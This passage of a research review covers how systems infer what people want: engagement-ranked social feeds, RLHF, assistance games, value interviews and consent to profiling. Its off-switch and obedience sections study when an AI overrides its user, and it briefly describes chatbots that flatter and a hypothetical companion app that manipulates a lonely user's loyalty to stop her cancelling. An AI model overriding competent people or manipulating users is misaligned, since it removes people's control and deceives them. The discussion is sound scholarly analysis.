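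That omission could reverse the result. If people had looked back over their new choices and disowned some of them, the other lottery would have become the right answer in those cases. An agent that had correctly predicted a disowned choice would lose a point, and an agent that had missed it would gain one. The agent with the choices led by only three points in a hundred, so it would fall behind if it had predicted two more disowned choices per hundred than the other agent. This may be unlikely for lotteries, since few people regret preferring a safe $6, but regret is easier to imagine when the choice is between keeping money and giving it to a stranger.

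A moral version would therefore need real consequences for somebody else, such as donations that the researchers pay out. It would also need a second score based on the choices that people endorse after time to reflect. People should say which choices they endorse before seeing what either agent predicted, because a fluent explanation could sway them.

Experiments should repeat some questions to measure how accurately any agent could predict people's answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over several days which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. When a pair was repeated, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often for harder cases. Even an agent that knew everyone's usual answer would be wrong that often. Keswani and colleagues point out that some of these changes may come from tiredness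 and others from a real change of mind, that an agent should treat the two differently, and that it is seldom possible to tell them apart from choices alone.

How people pass on their wishes can also change what they ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and nobody could check the rolls. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% asked for honesty when they wrote an explicit rule for each roll, 50% when they picked a set of examples to train the machine on, and 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

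Here, showing a machine what to do by picking examples led to more cheating than spelling out the rule. Köbis and colleagues think this is because vague methods let people profit from a lie without having to ask for it. But an agent trained on how people reported their own rolls would have been honest for nearly all of them. A moral version of the lottery experiment should therefore use choices people made for themselves, before they knew an agent would copy them.

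It should also include things that some people would refuse to do at any price, because instructions have an advantage there that lotteries can't reveal. Someone can write "never invest my money in tobacco" in a few seconds, but an agent can't infer that rule from their 13 past choices if none of them involved a tobacco company.

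## Feeds ranked by what people click

A recommender system, the program that chooses and orders the posts in a social media feed, infers what people want from what they click, watch and share, since they rarely give it written instructions. These systems are the largest working attempt to serve people according to their revealed preferences. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes this as people teaching its algorithms what they want to see.

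### From clicks to a ranking and back

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform removes illegal posts, selects candidate posts for each user and ranks them. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants people to keep using the platform, but "keep people entertained" is too vague a goal to determine which of two posts should rank higher. Platforms therefore use engagement as a measurable stand-in, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

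The system that ranks a feed records how each user engages with posts, predicts how they will engage with new ones, ranks the new posts by those predictions, and records what the user does next. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

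The ranking depends on how much each prediction counts. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, point out. With only those two predictions, a post's score would be

score = chance of a like + 27 × chance of a reply.

Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. She has a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 1% chance of replying. If a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 27, the photo scores 0.127 and the political post 0.29, so she sees the political post first. If she replies that it is disgraceful, the system logs a reply and becomes more likely to show her similar posts.

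A user's click log reflects what the system chose to offer her as well as what she wants. Suppose she opens 40% of the crime videos an app offers her and 30% of the cookery videos. The app starts by offering equal numbers of each, then sets each day's mix in proportion to her clicks the day before. On the tenth day, 95% of the videos she opens are about crime, although her tastes haven't changed. The app could correct for this by dividing her clicks on each kind of video by the number of that kind it offered, which still gives 40% and 30%. It can't calculate a rate for gardening videos if it has never offered her one.

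### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each one expressed and made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

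The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the same set of about twenty tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. The table compares the feeds and gives the effects of engagement ranking in standard deviations.

| | Engagement ranking, compared with latest tweets first | Ranking by stated preference, compared with engagement ranking |
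|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | Lower |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | Lower |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | Higher |
| Authors' hostility to their political opponents | +0.24 | Lower |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 | No significant difference |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 | No significant difference |

Overall, people wanted to see the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking, so the ranking kept people's attention while showing them political tweets they said they wanted less than the chronological ones.

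The audit didn't record whether participants engaged with these tweets, so some of the gap could come from Twitter predicting their engagement badly. The questions about anger and hostility may also have made people more critical of angry tweets than they would be while scrolling.

The chronological feed reflects the engagement ranking as well as users' own choices, because users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. Authors may also learn to write the kinds of posts that the ranking promotes, which would put more angry posts in the chronological feed too. For both reasons, the audit may understate how much engagement ranking has changed what people see.

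Ranking by stated preference would also have shown readers less disagreement. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

Milli and colleagues suggest that this preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. They contrast it with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to others of their own race or religion. They also tried a modified ranking that placed less hostile tweets higher when a person wanted several tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The modified ranking may work differently on a real platform, which has far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

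### Stated values and promoted values

A tweet someone wants to see may still have little to do with their values. Epstein and colleagues compared 715 American X users' answers about Schwartz's 19 values with the values a language model identified in their feeds. The values in posts from accounts people followed had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with their stated values. For the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts, the correlation was −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

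X could have produced this result without misjudging each person's values. Its ranking promoted conservation values most and demoted self-transcendence, whereas people in the Reddit study described earlier put self-transcendence well above conservation. If that order is also usual on X, pushing everyone's feed the same way would produce a negative average, with a larger mismatch for people who care less about tradition and order.

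Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). If people often reply in order to argue, a feed that weights replies heavily will keep showing them posts they object to. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. The evidence is also thin, because they had value labels for only 961 acts of engagement, from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement overall, there were about 65.

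### How longer sessions can mean less benefit

A platform could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' welfare. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

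In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item in the feed has a probability *p*, called the content's moreishness, of appealing to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it has a probability *q* of wanting another. Every item also takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

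The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, impulse keeps the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost *W* each. The averages for a whole session are therefore

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self never opens the app if the benefit would be negative. The table shows the effect of more moreish content when *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

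| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, where each change looks like an improvement until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

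Better content also lengthens sessions. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.80 to 0.83, the user again views about six items, but the benefit rises to 2.9. The platform can't tell from session length whether the user is better or worse off than before.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system can't learn this kind of normative assumption from behaviour alone. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will benefit from a visit, so on average nobody is worse off for opening the app. It therefore can't describe someone who expects to enjoy ten minutes of videos every night and regrets it every time.

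### When clicks remain a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, maximising engagement can fail the user in only two ways. The content that keeps people longest may be more moreish than the content that benefits them most, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. In the second case, for example, someone has to watch a series of instructional videos because the platform doesn't show them the short one that would have been enough.

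Engagement therefore works well as a guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness never exceeds *a*, every item's average value is within *b* of some typical value *v*₀, and the feed that is best for the user keeps them for *T* items. Ranking by engagement then costs the user at most

2*bT* + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.05, *v*₀ = 1.5 and *T* = 5, the loss is at most 0.67, compared with a benefit of about 2.5 from the best feed. These conditions might hold for an app with only recipes, but are much less likely to hold for a feed that mixes family news, political arguments and gambling clips.

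A platform can check these conditions by asking people, but not from clicks alone. If users say they wanted to view five items and the log shows they viewed six, the one unwanted item implies that *p*/(1 − *p*) = 1, so moreishness is 0.5. A platform can also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

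A user who quits has no unwanted viewing, so eliminating it shouldn't be the aim. Moreish content can also be more valuable. In the example above, suppose *v* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in *p*. The user's benefit then peaks at 3.5 when *p* is 0.5, compared with 2.5 when *p* is 0. But the platform would get the most viewing by raising *p* to about 0.86, where the user's benefit is again zero.

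### Letting users set the weights

A feed could let people choose which values to see more of, instead of inferring their values from engagement. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues built such a system for X in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026; preprint 2025). GPT-4o scores each post on Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6. Users weight each value with a slider, from −1 (less of this) to 1 (more of this). The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

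If someone weights caring at 1 and wealth at −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3. One weakness is that a post that contradicts a value scores 0 for it, so a post mocking kindness scores the same for caring as one about the weather.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared two unlabelled versions of their own feed. One was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a single value they had rated highly on a questionnaire. They identified the feed ranked by the value 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate ranged from 90% for protecting nature to 47% for not upsetting people.

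In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more. Some participants found it hard to choose only a few values, while others who had all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed. Among the 47 people who could use every slider, the settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at 0.39 on average. That is far from a perfect match, perhaps because what people want to see in a feed differs from what guides their lives.

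The order of posts in these participants' feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. That conclusion is too strong, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero with X's order. The system also re-ranked only posts that X had already selected for each participant, so the comparison leaves out the posts X had rejected.

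The experiments show that people can often recognise the effect of their settings, but not that they prefer the resulting feed or would still like it after a month.

### Interviews, surveys and other rankings

Simpler controls already exist. Facebook has a "Not Interested" button for short videos, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). But the button only lets people reject videos the system has already shown them.

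An interview can bring out wishes that people wouldn't think to put on a form. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed built from an interview to a baseline feed 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. People who filled in a structured form instead preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, which is not a significant difference.

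Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 young Americans put together a news feed for an imaginary person. The researchers chose participants who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts, so the study can't show how common this gap is. Participants found the feeds they made more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, although they were judging their own work. They prioritised accuracy and diversity but also included entertaining posts, so what people say they want isn't always a stricter version of what they click.

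In the largest independent field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested rankings that researchers had designed to reduce political hostility. For six months around the 2024 American election, they changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people using desktop computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, and another added news from reliable sources.

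On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking didn't maximise even the time people spent on its desktop site. However, the experiment couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

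People also reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings (0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. A ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced hostility without a significant drop in reported experience. Designers who ignore clicks can therefore still improve a feed by one standard while making it worse by another.

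Platforms have begun to use survey answers in their rankings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%, and Meta now uses the model to move videos modestly up or down in the feed. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%.

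The question a platform asks determines what its system learns. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions at Meta, each answered about 59,000 to 76,000 times. The questions were whether a video matched people's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for similar videos. The survey appeared at random, even after skipped videos, so it didn't depend on what people chose to watch, but it covered only videos the system had recommended.

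The researchers chose the question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used it increased both engagement and return visits. This choice fits a pattern Edelman and colleagues describe, in which companies turn a user's wish for meaningful connection into engagement figures and then into daily active users. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth people's time, so the two often agree but are not interchangeable. Someone might say that they are very likely to come back for more gambling clips but that none of the clips were worth their time. A system trained on the first answer would show them more of these clips than one trained on the second.

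## Proposals for how AI systems should learn values

People who build feeds must decide whether a click, a rating or an intention to return counts as what the viewer wants. Researchers in value learning face the same decision for AI systems in general. Some would keep learning from behaviour but design the system to treat its conclusions as uncertain. Others would rely on judgements people give deliberately, or stop treating preferences as the target.

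### Learning from behaviour while staying uncertain

Stuart Russell and colleagues have since worked on a flaw in inverse reinforcement learning. A system that learns someone's reward function by watching them get coffee every morning could adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. It should instead aim for what is best by the person's reward function, which it doesn't know at the start.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Both can therefore gain if the person teaches the robot what earns the reward.

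In one of their examples, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot with no other information would conclude only that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that a system is learning from them may act differently from people working alone, and a system that ignores this will misinterpret their behaviour.

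Uncertainty about what its user wants also gives a system a reason to accept correction, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a travel assistant is considering a non-refundable hotel. It estimates a 70% chance that the booking is worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Booking at once is worth 2.5 on average. If the assistant asks first, and the user always knows whether the booking is good, the user rejects the bad bookings and the average rises to 7.

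Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Asking is then worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which is better than booking at once if *e* is below 39%. If the assistant were 95% sure that the hotel was good, asking would be worthwhile only if the user was wrong less than 7% of the time. A system that is certain what someone wants has no reason to defer to them if they might make a mistake.

Sometimes a system is right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a system to override a competent adult it had wrongly judged error-prone. Designers can't solve this by making the system as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be little use. In the researchers' simulations, the system produced the most value when its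 uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined in *Should Robots be Obedient?* what happens when a system's model of a person is wrong. Their simulated system received orders, inferred the person's preferences from them and decided whether to obey. With a correct model, it could always serve an imperfect person better than a system that obeyed every order. If it chose the preferences that best explained the orders, its actions stayed the same even when it misjudged how random the person's mistakes were. But if its model left out something the person cared about, it disobeyed too often, and the person could be better off with a system that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer.

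This result is reassuring only about random mistakes. It doesn't help with the man who opens outrage posts, because his impulse always pushes him the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour alone can't show which model of error is right.

A system can sometimes detect that its model has left something out. Suppose three trains take two, three and four hours and cost £20, £30 and £40, and a traveller orders a ticket for the three-hour train. However the system weighs time against money, the three-hour train is never the single best choice. The traveller may have a reason that isn't in the model, such as meeting a friend on board. Milli and colleagues propose that a system obey its first several orders, count those it can't explain, and keep obeying if there are many.

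Even someone who never errs may be unable to correct a system that treats their actions only as efficient steps towards a goal. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give the example of a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Adding a block at the side is the only good next move for one shape, but one of two equally good moves for another, so seeing that move doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a 25% chance, its estimate rises only to 40%, so it completes the other shape. Whenever its initial estimate is below a third, neither of the person's possible moves can stop it from doing so.

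Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot interpret each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal, and they prove that this works for a limited class of tasks. The method suits a person working beside a robot better than a person scrolling through a feed, because most clicks aren't meant as messages to the company that runs the feed.

Scale is becoming less of an obstacle. Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), earlier algorithms performed well in tests but had not been proven optimal.

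The main difficulty is still how to model human error. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest narrowing the possible models by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, a man who renews the same phone contract every year may be avoiding an afternoon of comparing tariffs, so his renewals are weak evidence that he likes the company. Decisions he made after long thought would be stronger evidence of what he prefers. The assumption is reasonable for phone contracts, but it doesn't settle the case of the outrage posts, because an easy read at the end of a long day may be what the man wants.

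### Asking people to compare answers

Developers can ask people for judgements instead of interpreting their everyday behaviour. They commonly train language models this way, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts. People compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any answer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

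The usual version uses the noisy-choice formula given earlier, with scores in place of values. If people prefer answer A to answer B in 75% of comparisons, A's score is about 1.1 higher. The method's great advantage is that people can recognise a better answer without being able to write one or grade it on a scale. They also know they are giving a judgement, unlike someone scrolling through a feed.

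But a comparison is still a choice, and the formula treats the answer people pick more often as the better one. A rater who prefers the longer of two medical answers may have checked that it is more accurate, or may just be impressed by its length. The reward model gives the longer answer the same credit either way. The ratings that taught chatbots to flatter people, described earlier, were also deliberate judgements.

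The 75% could also mean that everyone wavers between the two answers, or that three quarters of people firmly favour A and a quarter firmly favour B. The difference in scores is 1.1 either way, but in the second case a single model will reliably give a quarter of people the answer they don't want. Developers would need to know who the raters were to distinguish the two cases. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they read didn't refer to any specific group whose values an AI system should follow.

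Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Their ratings don't show what would be good for the user overall, so a reward model trained on them may fail outside that setting. Raters also judge a response before anyone has acted on it, so they may approve a savings plan that leaves someone short of money ten years later.

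Some of these problems would be less serious if the reward model represented its own uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a system can remain under the supervision of imperfectly rational people only if it represents this uncertainty. A single score does not show when the model has seen few comparisons of a particular kind, so a system that relies on the score has no basis for deciding when to ask.

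### Looking for the reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to both approaches for treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A record that a woman preferred one film to another doesn't show whether she chose it because it was funny or because it was short, so it is little help in choosing a third film for her.

People may also have no preference between two options without regarding them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. If people regarded the two as equal, adding $10 to one would make them prefer it, but for most people it wouldn't. A single reward score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

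They propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then acts. If a user were choosing between countries, a system built this way could point out that the user had not decided how to weigh freedom against security, whereas a system that gave each country a single score would have to pick one.

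*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also objects that people form preferences partly through using the system. Suppose a video app spends a year getting someone used to 20-second clips and then supplies them perfectly. The app now satisfies his preferences, so by that standard it is a success and can't be distinguished from an app that served the tastes he started with.

For assistants that help with many parts of a person's life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore replace the person's preferences with norms for a good assistant, negotiated among everyone affected. They accept reward scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Because the norms are shared, an assistant can follow them without measuring each person's values, but it can't use them to work out which charity a particular user would support.

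Many developers already write such norms in plain language. Edelman and colleagues argue that plain text leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts. People asked to write down their values also tend to offer political slogans. Edelman and colleagues favour thick models, which would restrict what counts as a value and record how values support one another.

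Their most developed example is an interview method by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, who also co-wrote the thick-models paper. A language model asks people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, instead of asking which answer they prefer, which would split them into the usual camps. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to name considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience.

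In a second stage, participants see pairs of these values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser in that situation. The judgements form a network, and an algorithm finds the values that people collectively consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject, but it shows that people accepted the procedure, not that the interviews found the values they live by. People can name compassion in an interview without having to act on it, and the values they profess on questionnaires correlate with their conduct at only about 0.2. The language model may also supply some of the wording. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what users would have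 said unprompted from suggestions they accepted.

The method also excludes some things that people sincerely value. It rules out anything that is only a means to something else. Edelman and colleagues give the example of acquiring wealth, but Schwartz's questionnaires treat wealth as part of the value of power. Similarly, a devout participant might say that obeying scripture is the value, and that talking to mentors is a milder substitute the interviewer found easier to accept. The designers intend to restrict only the form of values, not their content, but these examples suggest that the two are hard to separate.

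Thick values are also hard to measure. When Smart and colleagues classified papers by whether they described values thinly or thickly, their annotators agreed on only 52.8% of the papers, even using the team's own definitions. This evidence is indirect because they were classifying papers, not people, but an assistant would have to make finer distinctions about someone it had known for a week. Only 3% of the papers took a thick approach. Edelman and colleagues describe their own programme as "still mostly theoretical", and nobody has yet shown that the programme predicts what people will endorse better than a questionnaire does.

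### Asking people to confirm or correct a guess

A system could also combine these sources by using digital traces to suggest what someone values and then asking them about it. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment gives some reason to try this, because people's past choices contained information that they had left out of their instructions. Edelman and colleagues describe an assistant that learns its user is interested in healthy living and asks what healthy living means to them. If the user says it means enjoying physical activity, the assistant shouldn't focus on improving their blood test results.

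A donation assistant could misjudge the retired Fox News reader described earlier, who cares most about refugees and the climate. Suppose its model classes him as low in universalism from a month of browsing data. The model has an AUROC of 0.60, so its labels are right about 57% of the time. The assistant then asks whether he would rather support his town's food bank or a refugee charity abroad, and he picks the refugee charity. If such answers indicate the right group 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the chance that he is high in universalism rises from 43% to 81%.

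If he had picked the food bank, the assistant would have estimated an 88% chance that he was low in universalism, compared with 85% without the log.

A log is more useful for deciding what to ask. If the man has opened a refugee charity's donation page four times without giving, the assistant can ask whether he meant to donate. He can explain in a sentence what no model of his clicks could determine, such as whether the form put him off, he couldn't afford to give that month, or he was checking the address for a friend.

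The assistant should ask the user about his values before it reveals its guess, because a fluent account of them could sway his answer. It should also offer him real alternatives. If he corrects the guess, the assistant should give his correction far more weight than another click, because it will soon return to its first guess if it treats the correction as one more observation among ten thousand.

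An AI system should also ask about particular actions where it can. "Should I send this month's £20 to the refugee charity?" is harder to answer insincerely than "Do you care about refugees?" because the answer is definite and has a cost.

### People who never agreed to a profile

An assistant that asks its user to confirm a guess about their values reveals that it made one. An advertiser or a political campaign can use the same guess without telling anyone, and can benefit even if its model of the person is inaccurate.

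Suppose a campaign uses a model with an AUROC of 0.60 to rank a million people by how much they value tradition, and writes to the top 100,000. As in the earlier example of ranking volunteers, about 65% of them will be above average, compared with half if the campaign chose people at random. If its message wins over 3% of people who are above average and 1% of the rest, it gains 2,300 supporters instead of 2,000. These response rates are invented, and whether messages matched to people's values are more persuasive is a separate question. But if they are, the campaign gets 15% more supporters for the same postage, even though it misjudged 35,000 of the people it wrote to.

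Low accuracy therefore doesn't protect people from being sorted in bulk. It can make things worse for people who are misclassified, because they receive messages or offers chosen for someone else and have no profile to look up and correct.

Consent is difficult to obtain from everyone a model scores, because only the people it learns from have to answer a questionnaire. The students in Silva, Lo and Lim's study chose to share their posts, but the model was then used to score tens of thousands of other people on Twitter. The students couldn't give permission for those people, and someone who agreed to make their posts public may not have agreed to an estimate of how much they value power.

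Conversation makes this problem more serious because people tell chatbots things they would never post publicly. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them. For example, a companion app that had learned how much a lonely user values loyalty could appeal to her loyalty whenever she tried to cancel her subscription. Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues had agreed to take part and saw the profiles at the end, but a commercial chatbot could build the same profile from ordinary use and never show it to the user.

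Consent would therefore have to cover the inference and its purpose as well as the data. The retired man might let an assistant estimate his values to choose charities, but refuse to let the same company use the estimate to sell him insurance. He would need to be able to see the profile, delete it, and keep using the assistant if he refused consent. A single "accept all" button would not be enough, because he might tap it just to close the box.
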